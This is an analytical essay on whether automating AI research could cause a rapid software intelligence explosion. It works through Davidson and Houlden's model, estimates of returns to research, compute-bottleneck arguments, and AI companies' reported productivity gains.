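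A lot of work also has to wait for physical processes or other people. *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that a customer support agent can only talk as fast as the customer. If a drug project spends a fifth of its time on thinking and the rest on trials, instant thinking would make it only 1.25 times as fast. A smarter team might speed it up much more by choosing better trials and needing fewer of them.

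In AI research, a superintelligent researcher's advantage over a human one depends on what people are missing. According to the essay, the superintelligent researcher might be three times as productive if each advance needs results from many routine experiments, or a thousand times as productive if people regularly overlook breakthroughs they could have found in existing data. The author doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

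Scientists have sometimes overlooked breakthroughs. Evidence for natural selection, for example, was everywhere long before Darwin. General relativity is a stronger case, because physicists did not need it to explain the observations of the time. *Intermediate Superintelligence* reports a general feeling among physicists that the theory might have come much later without Einstein. If so, a small advantage in insight saved many years of ordinary research.

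In 1905, Einstein proposed that light comes in packets and suggested experiments to test the theory. According to *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, Robert Millikan's experiments confirmed the predictions, yet Millikan insisted that the theory had no sound basis. Most doubts ended only in 1923, after further experiments. Einstein's intelligence had put him 18 years ahead of most other physicists, but he couldn't get them to accept the theory sooner. An AI company that trusts its own systems could act on their ideas sooner, though it would still have to run the experiments.

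Comments on the post give two reasons why AI might not repeat Einstein's leap. First, the easier discoveries may be gone, since billions more people and decades of research have produced few comparable breakthroughs. Second, evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so a small change in one brain could bring a large improvement, whereas developers already train AI for abstract reasoning and may have used up the easy gains. The second argument is more persuasive, but it concerns how quickly AI would become more insightful, not how valuable the extra insight would be.

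A low ceiling in one field also needn't hold back a system that can work in many. Greenblatt notes that an AI may have several routes to the same goal. An AI that can't predict the weather a month ahead, for example, could still breed crops that survive a drought.

### From games to research

Games are unusually good settings for machines to improve in because the rules are exact, every game has a clear result, and a program can practise against itself as often as its computing budget allows. AlphaGo Zero needed all three to learn without human examples. In most research and engineering, a trial costs money and takes time, and experts may disagree about whether it succeeded.

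The record from games is good evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point. The best human players were not close to the limit in chess or Go, despite centuries of practice and study. The record is weaker evidence about how quickly machines improve past human level, because chess programs would have needed nearly eight years for a gain that AlphaGo Zero may have made in months, and both could play as many practice games as their hardware allowed.

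Mathematics and programming are most like games, because a computer can often check the answers. AI research is only partly like this. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contestant finds out in under two minutes whether a new idea trains a small model faster. To learn whether the same idea helps a leading model, a company may have to train one, which takes about three months.

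## How much progress could automated AI research make in a year?

Unlike human researchers, AI systems that do AI research run on the software they are improving. Better software gives their company a better product and also lets the same chips run more researchers, or faster or smarter ones, which may find the next improvement sooner. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so progress speeds up only if the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

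*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates both outcomes with a simple example. A company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs 18. Two researchers take three months to write six papers, and then four researchers take 4.5 months to write 18. Progress fizzles out because each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

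If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first takes two months, the second 1.5 and the third a little over 1.1. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months. Real software has an effective limit, so progress would slow down before then. Between these two cases, if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, progress continues at a constant rate and *r* is 1. The fizzle has an *r* of about 0.6 and the acceleration about 1.7.

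### The model

Davidson and Houlden's August 2025 paper for Forethought turns this loop into a forecast. It starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 copies and 900 times as much research labour. Its stock of chips stays fixed from that point. The model has three equations:

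dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. R is the total research input, which combines research labour L with the computation C available for experiments. Labour is proportional to software because the researchers run on it. The constants a, b, c and d set the starting speed, and the three exponents determine what happens next:

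- α is the weight of labour in research, compared with experiments. At the central value of 0.5, they have equal weight.
- λ reflects how much researchers get in each other's way when they work in parallel. The central value is 0.6, for which Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence.
- β reflects how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Its central value is 0.25.

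Putting the second and third equations into the first, and dividing by S, gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = constant × S^(λα − β)

C is part of the constant because the company gets no new chips. When software doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα − β), and the time needed for the next doubling changes by the inverse. Davidson and Houlden write *p* for λα and *r* for λα/β, which gives their rule:

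next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The central values are 0.3 for *p* and 1.2 for *r*. One doubling of software doubles the research labour, which by itself would make progress 2^0.3 times as fast, or 23% faster. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, which slows progress by 16%. Together, the two effects make progress about 3.5% faster. If *r* were below 1, the growing difficulty would outweigh the extra labour, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

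*r* determines whether progress speeds up, and *p* determines how sharply. In one illustration, Eth and Davidson ignore the losses from parallel work. With an *r* of about 3 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If *p* were 0.3, those three would take 26, 23 and 20 days.

Davidson and Houlden also lower *r* by a fixed amount after each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the effective limit. Progress therefore starts to slow once *r* falls below 1, well before that limit.

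### Estimating r from past research

If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a study in which the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. Eth and Davidson recommend taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt", because the assumptions behind it are questionable.

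Most of their other estimates come from work described in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
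| Reinforcement learning, amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, and even its range includes values below 1. All the figures measure only efficiency. Eth and Davidson think *r* could be up to twice as high once you include techniques such as fine-tuning, and perhaps twice as high again because software also makes AI more capable. Their best guess for *r* is 1 to 4 under recent conditions and 0.5 to 2 with a fixed stock of chips.

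Davidson and Houlden go through similar adjustments one at a time:

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with image recognition | 1.4 |
| Double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Allow for the lack of new chips for experiments | 3 |
| Allow for having no larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
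| Allow for the easier improvements that people will have found by 2030 | 1.2 |

The fifth step uses two measurements of how quickly image recognition became more efficient. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured progress at a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to ever-larger hardware and multiply *r* by 9/16. In the last step, they assume that *r* falls steadily towards zero as software approaches its limit.

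The final value of *r* depends heavily on the factor of 2 used for capability. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If the factor were 1.5 and the other steps stayed the same, the final *r* would be about 0.9, and progress would slow down from the start.

Davidson later checked this part of the model against a survey of AI researchers and Greenblatt's estimate of what effective compute is worth. The model's central values imply that ten times more effective compute makes a researcher's progress about 4 times as fast, but the new calculation gave only 2.2 times. He concluded that he may have given too much weight to capability, though he thought the new calculation also had an implausible consequence.

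The opposite error is also possible, because extra ability might help more above the human range than within it. A researcher smarter than all previous ones should find ideas that none of them could reach. Davidson accepts this as a reason to expect larger gains, but his data come from people, so they don't cover ability above the human range.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more pessimistic. It estimates *r* from growth figures for AI labs and finds that accounting for limited computation reduces *r* by a factor of about three, to below 1. That calculation gives computation two-thirds of the weight in research, compared with half in the Forethought model.

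The NanoGPT speedrun offers another rough check, with the advantage that the training hardware never changed. People had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest, and METR estimates that another 1% of speed costs about $2,500. So 1% more effort buys about 1% more speed, which is an *r* of 1. If the next 1% cost only $1,000, *r* would be 2.5. But contestants borrowed many of their early ideas, and the $250,000 leaves out the work of inventing them. Including that work would raise *r*, because the same $2,500 would then be a smaller percentage increase in effort. On the other hand, borrowing is now harder, and finding original ideas takes far more work, so past averages could overstate future returns.

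None of this evidence settles whether *r* will be above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects that uncertainty better than their central value of 1.2 does.

### The initial speed-up

The 900-fold increase in labour does not make research 900 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates of how much faster software would improve just after full automation.

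| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers guess the overall effect | 10-fold |
| The same five guess the effect of each source of improvement separately | 28-fold |
| Researchers estimate how much having less computation would slow them down | 21-fold |
| A breakdown made for the *AI 2027* scenario, for an AI that is superhuman at coding | 5-fold |
| The same breakdown, for an AI that is superhuman at research | 417-fold |
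| The model's own equations | 15-fold |

In the last method, making each researcher 30 times as fast raises the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers raises it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8-fold, because they get in each other's way. Together, the two changes raise the pace about 15-fold.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, because AI systems that fall short of full automation would already have made some of the easier discoveries. The correction is sensible, but the estimates are mostly guesses by a handful of people, and nobody has yet seen how a research team with 900 times more labour would perform.

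### Does a three-month doubling make sense?

To turn an eightfold speed-up into a schedule, we need to know how fast software has been improving. Davidson and Houlden assume that it has been doubling every three months, or improving 16-fold a year. They also say that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, half from software and half from chips. Because the two gains multiply, each half is about 3.2-fold. At that rate, software doubles every 7.2 months, not every three.

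The two figures are compatible only because they use different units. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency, the software half of effective compute, doubles every six months. That is fourfold a year, close enough to 3.2-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates with similar doubling times of six to eight months, although it argues that they measure different things.

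The simulation instead measures software by the research labour it provides. Any improvement that helps as much as having twice as many copies counts as one doubling. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of labour, because it makes the AI researchers smarter and also lets more of them run on the same hardware. A doubling time of six months therefore becomes three. They used the same uncertain factor of two to raise *r*, so an error in it would affect both *r* and the doubling time.

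The units also cause a problem with the software ceiling. Davidson and Houlden place it 6 to 16 years of ordinary AI progress beyond full automation, with a median of 11, and say they convert each year into four doublings. That is right for effective compute, which gets about two doublings a year from software and two from chips, but a year of overall progress is worth eight doublings of labour. At four doublings a year, the highest ceiling would be 64 doublings of labour, or only eight years of overall progress, so no simulation could reach ten years. Some published simulations do, so they must have used a higher ceiling than the paper describes. At eight doublings a year, the median ceiling is 88 doublings.

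### One year, worked through

The first doubling after full automation takes an eighth of three months, or 11.4 days. The table applies the rule from there, with *r* starting at 1.2, *p* at 0.3 and the ceiling 88 doublings away.

| Doubling | *r* at its start | Length in days | Days since full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 33 |
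| 4th | 1.16 | 10.3 | 43 |
| 5th | 1.15 | 10.1 | 54 |
| 10th | 1.08 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 | 153 |
| 30th | 0.80 | 11.7 | 287 |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 | 357 |

Software progress speeds up for about five months, peaks at nearly 11 times its recent pace, and then slows. By the end of the year, software has doubled about 35 times. At the old rate of four doublings a year, that would have taken nearly nine years.

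But in those nine years, growing numbers of chips would have contributed as much progress as software did. If the number of chips is fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so nine years of software progress count as only about 4.4 years of overall AI progress. Likewise, three years of overall progress require six years of software progress, or 24 doublings.

With the median inputs, most of the year's progress comes from the sudden arrival of a huge workforce. If software improved at a constant eight times the old pace all year, it would double 32 times. The feedback loop, in which that workforce improves itself, adds only about three more doublings.

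### The results

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. They also tried a variant that allows for retraining and another in which automation arrives gradually.

| Version | At least 3 years of progress within a year | At least 10 years within a year | At least 3 years within four months | At least 10 years within four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
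| Main model | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

They round the main results to a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year and a 20% chance of at least ten. They think 30 years of progress within one year would take a major change in how AI works.

We can see what drives these results by changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their medians. The baseline, with every input at its median, is 4.4 years of progress in the first year.

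| Input | Lowest value | Progress in the first year | Highest value | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.0 years | 3.6 | 11 years |
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 1.1 years | 32 | 6.7 years |
| Software ceiling | 6 years | 3.4 years | 16 years | 5.2 years |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 4.3 years | 0.6 | 4.5 years |

The returns to research, *r*, affect the result most. If *r* is 3.6, software reaches the ceiling within the year and makes most of that progress in the first four months. If *r* is 0.4, AI improves about as fast as it does now, even though the company gets no new chips. A low initial speed-up reduces progress almost as much as a low *r* does. With the other inputs at their medians, a speed-up of about five is enough to produce three years of progress in one year.

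Making ten years of progress in one year is much harder. The ceiling has to be more than ten years of progress away, and *r* has to stay favourable for most of that distance. The ceiling matters a great deal in that case, though it makes little difference when *r* starts at 1.2.

All these results depend on the rule continuing to hold over an enormous range. Thirty-five doublings would multiply the effective research workforce by about 34 billion. Davidson agrees that this would be unrealistic for literal copies, which would soon run out of separate things to do. He expects most of the gain to come from smarter researchers. His calculation assumes that greater intelligence can be converted into a number of copies, and that extra copies never stop helping. Both assumptions are unrealistic, and he hopes their errors roughly cancel, but there is no obvious reason why the errors should be the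 same size.

The single number for software also does not show where the progress comes from. Davidson and Houlden do not model, for example, how AI systems would create better training data or which skills would improve first. They extrapolate their forecast from past inputs and outputs, and call it a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

### Time to retrain

A new training method improves AI systems only after someone trains a system with it. In the worked example, software doubles about every ten days, while training a leading model takes about three months. Researchers would therefore make about nine doublings' worth of discoveries before the first new model was ready.

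Eth and Davidson think the time needed for training runs would delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Some improvements, such as better fine-tuning or better programs around the model, need no long training run. A company can also use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Companies now choose long runs partly because waiting does them little harm, and they would have more reason to hurry if a model became outdated within weeks.

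Davidson and Houlden build this trade-off into their retraining variant. Each time software progress becomes twice as fast, training time has to halve, which uses up one doubling of software. In a typical run with accelerating progress, software doubles about five times before the pace doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times. If we write *x* for the exponent in the original rule, p × (1/r − 1), the new exponent is:

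x / (1 + |x|)

This brings the exponent closer to zero, so progress speeds up more gradually. It also slows down more gradually, because a company can return to longer training runs once discoveries become less frequent. The two effects nearly cancel, so the results hardly change.

However, this variant covers only the further shortening of training runs after research has sped up. Davidson and Houlden include the delay at the start in their estimate of the initial speed-up. If the researchers they relied on did not fully consider how long new models take to train, the median of 8 is too high, and the variant does not correct it. I expect this would matter most in the first few months, when runs would still be long and researchers would have had little time to shorten them.

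### Gradual automation

AI will probably take over research in stages. In the gradual variant, AI first speeds up software progress by 10%, and the boost grows steadily over five years to a final factor of 2 to 32. Because this version starts with software at an earlier stage, Davidson and Houlden raise the median *r* from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median ceiling from 11 to 14 years.

In the variant with a gradual start, the chance of ten years of progress within one year is 32%, up from 17% in the matching run of the main model. Davidson has explained that the variant's higher inputs cause the increase, and that with unchanged inputs a gradual start would make progress slower. The variant is more realistic than a sudden switch, but its results mainly show again how sensitive the forecast is to *r* and the ceiling.

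### Greenblatt's six OOMs

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt's median estimate for the first year after full automation is six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress. That is about five years of progress at what he takes to be the current rate, 1.2 OOMs a year.

Greenblatt's median is somewhat higher than the 4.4 years in the worked example, and two of his assumptions explain most of the difference. He expects algorithms to improve about 15 times as fast as they do with human researchers, while Davidson and Houlden use 8 times. Using 15 in their rule raises the first year's progress to about 5.8 years' worth, or 5.8 OOMs at their rate of one OOM a year. Greenblatt also assumes the company's computation grows 3.5-fold during the year, which adds another half an OOM.

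The two forecasts therefore agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they rely on much of the same evidence and similar reasoning about returns to research. Greenblatt is also very unsure of his median. He sees a one-in-four chance of less than 2.5 OOMs (about two years of progress) and a one-in-four chance of more than 12.

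## Would a fixed supply of chips hold the research back?

Davidson and Houlden's forecast assumes that extra researchers keep speeding up progress even if their company gets no new chips. The main argument for smaller jumps is that, without new chips, extra researchers would eventually stop speeding it up. Researchers can rarely tell by thinking alone whether a new training method works, so they have to test it by training models, which takes chips. A million brilliant researchers would choose and design experiments better than a thousand good researchers would, but once nobody can improve the experiments any further, adding researchers achieves nothing. Progress would then slow down, because each new improvement takes more experiments to find than the last.

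### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers' salaries double relative to the price of computation. If companies respond by doubling the computation they use per researcher, σ is 1. If they use four times as much, σ is 2, and if they can't change that amount, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard production function to AI research:

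F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is the computation available for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight of computation. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which is how Davidson and Houlden combine the two inputs.

Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. Full automation then multiplies labour by 900, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, while the chips stay the same:

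- With σ at 1, F = 1^0.5 × 900^0.5 = 30.
- With σ at 0.5, F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/900) = 1.998.

In the second case, the chips contribute 0.5 to the denominator however large the workforce becomes, so research effort can't more than double. The table gives results for other values, leaving out the losses from researchers getting in each other's way.

| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
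|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 4.5-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.91 | 17-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold | none |
| 2.58 | about 300-fold | none |

Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, software progress could accelerate without end only if improvements became easier to find as software got better, so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion on their own. They consider this fairly implausible.

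### What AI companies' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries during that time, and the companies used far more computation per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computation.

They also tried a second version, in which the scarce input is the number of experiments near the size of a leading model. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, even though chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computation, which suggests that they couldn't replace the experiments with labour. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero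 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The estimate then depends only on how the companies' headcounts varied, so it is poor evidence about experiments.

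The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computation differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a limit, though only at over 300 times the present research effort.

### The case for less than one OOM

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for a low σ in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They had no good estimate for AI research, so they used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They say this is low enough to end a software-only acceleration before efficiency improves by one order of magnitude (OOM). An AI company would then have to get more chips, and AI could speed that up only if companies used it throughout the chip industry and probably in much of the rest of the economy.

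Erdil and Barnett also point out that, among the software fields they studied, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in computation for experiments, each about three- to fourfold a year. They add that people have already automated much of research, first with programming libraries and laboratory equipment and more recently with AI coding tools, without an explosion of progress. Neither observation is conclusive. Spending on chips could be a result of fast progress as easily as a cause of it, and people still have to do the work that has not been automated. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is of low quality and that σ could be 1 or more in AI research.

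They don't explain how they get from a σ of 0.7 to less than one OOM, but Davidson and Houlden's central values lead to about the same result. With σ at 0.7, research effort can rise at most fivefold, and losses from parallel work limit the speedup to about 2.6-fold. As improvements become harder to find, the pace falls back to today's by the time training efficiency has improved about sevenfold. With σ at 0.83, the same calculation allows training efficiency to improve about 64-fold, or nearly two OOMs.

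### Davidson's replies

In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson gives little weight to estimates from manufacturing, because they typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research would change it by several orders of magnitude. Longer-term estimates also tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

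The manufacturing estimates also describe the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, and their median answer was six times as fast. If that is right, this change alone would exceed the fivefold limit implied by a σ of 0.7.

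He thinks it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up progress less than tenfold. Such researchers could have better ideas, stop failing experiments early, and make every part of the system more efficient, while a washing machine factory offers few comparable opportunities. A company with OpenAI's chips but much slower and less able researchers would also surely make slower progress than OpenAI, and it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level OpenAI has now. But this coincidence is less strange than it seems, because companies choose how much to spend on staff and chips, and they try to avoid having so much of one that it sits idle for lack of the other.

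Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He says differences within this range matter little while the AI workforce provides 10 to 1,000 times as much labour as people do. But labour increases 900-fold on the first day, close to the 1,000-fold limit, and research effort then rises 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 30-fold if it is 1.

The effect on further progress is larger still. If σ is 0.83, then once labour has risen 900-fold, adding another 1% of labour raises research effort by only 0.2%, instead of 0.5%. In Davidson and Houlden's model, this would reduce the returns to software research, *r*, from 1.2 to about 0.5. Progress would jump when automation arrived and slow down afterwards. With their other central values, *r* would stay above 1 only if σ were at least about 0.95.

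### Can experiments get cheaper?

Davidson replies more convincingly that the supply of experiments isn't fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model of a given ability with half the computation, so it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Both inputs then double, so neither limits the other and the value of σ doesn't matter. With Davidson and Houlden's other values, *r* could be as high as 2.4. That is an upper limit, because some of the progress in their model consists of researchers becoming smarter, which doesn't reduce the computation an experiment needs.

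Sceptics can answer that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones. Better algorithms don't increase the number of those tests, because a company also uses them to make its leading model more capable. If its chips could run 100 tests at a hundredth of the scale of its largest training run, they could still run only 100 after algorithms had become ten times as efficient.

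Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of large experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against a σ of zero, but a weaker one against 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for the fewer experiments. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the benefits of a few old ideas grew with scale, part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips did.

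The dispute therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Davidson also hopes that some methods of improving AI, such as writing better programs around the model, need few experiments, and a company would need only one of these methods to work. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

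More chips wouldn't necessarily restore a constant pace either. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory owner who doubles every input can at least make the same goods twice. But two research teams that do the same work mostly produce one set of ideas, so doubling both the researchers and the chips might speed up research by much less than a factor of two.

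### How strong is the feedback now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, including Whitfill and Wu, try to measure the feedback without first settling the value of σ. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in chips or human labour, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on three quantities:

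- The return to research is *r* for efficiency alone. The economists assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return is 1.
- The effect of efficiency on capability comes from the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- The effect of capability on research is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. The economists have almost no direct evidence about this.

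Progress accelerates if the product of the three is above 1. On the logarithmic scale that the economists use, the second quantity is 6.5, so the condition is:

1 × 6.5 × (effect of one ECI point on research effort) > 1

Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points and so roughly doubles research effort, and the next doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

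To estimate the real effect, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI multiplies their output by about four. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9% a point, well short of 15%. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort only about 1.5-fold, too little for self-sustaining acceleration.

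Small changes in the inputs can reverse this result. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for all training, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent effect would be 19% a point. But the economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and staff output is only one part of research effort. If experiments matter as much as labour, quadrupling output only doubles research effort, which lowers the effect to about 4% a point.

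In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They also think the effect of each ECI point is probably growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Even a real acceleration could be brief if AI improved only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computation. If AI cuts the computation for one step by a factor of 100 and can't improve the other, the total falls only to 50.5% of what it was. AI might also become excellent at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code faster, without getting much better at choosing research directions.

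### What the companies report

AI companies have the best data on these questions, but they choose what to publish and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports a fourfold gain in output, based on a March poll that asked 130 research staff to estimate how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

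Its tests of research skill are more informative. In one, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

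The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This is only one case, but sceptics predict this kind of failure, in which plentiful AI labour solves a small version of a problem but the large version still needs work. Anthropic also says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires computation.

Choosing what to do next remains harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

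Claude has also become much better at finishing whole pieces of work. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

Research may not speed up in proportion to the share of the work that AI does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. These tasks can limit progress just as a fixed stock of chips can. Anthropic expects code review to become such a limit if Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

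OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. This is strong evidence that the company finds AI labour useful, though it measures what goes into research and not the results. It also means that AIs doing research compete with their experiments for the same chips. If AI labour is making research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the return to research is too high for the present.

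### An experiment to settle it

None of these figures measures how much a company could achieve by adding labour without adding chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are the best way to find out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation. If σ is low, extra labour should help mainly the teams that also get extra computation. If σ is 1, extra labour should multiply progress by the same factor however many chips a team has.

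Such a trial would be expensive, so the economists also suggest using AI instead of human labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. The production function shows why the survey would be a poor substitute. The table gives the rise in research effort when only labour increases and both inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
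|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.38-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 0.83 | 1.40-fold | 2.8-fold | 6.0-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

No manager could reliably tell a 1.33-fold gain from a 1.41-fold one. A hundredfold increase would make the possibilities easy to tell apart, and AI agents make it feasible, because a company can start 99 more copies of an agent much more easily than hire 99 more researchers. The computation for running the agents must not come out of each team's allowance for experiments. The company would also have to test the resulting methods on a model near the size of its largest, because an improvement that works only on small models would not settle the main disagreement.

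## How soon after human-level AI do forecasters expect superintelligence?

Without results from such an experiment, forecasts of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence have to rely heavily on judgement. Most published forecasts give a date for AGI instead, and subtracting one forecast date from another doesn't give the interval between them. For example, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster who models AI progress, said his median date for AI that can automate coding was three years before his median date for AI that matches top experts at everything, but his median for the time between the two was 1.25 years.

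For example, suppose the first milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2, 4 or 9 years, and the second is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 6 years later. The median for the first is 4 years, and the median of the nine possible totals is 8 years. The median dates are therefore four years apart, even though the median interval is only two years. This happens because a long delay at either step pushes the second date back more than an early arrival brings it forward.

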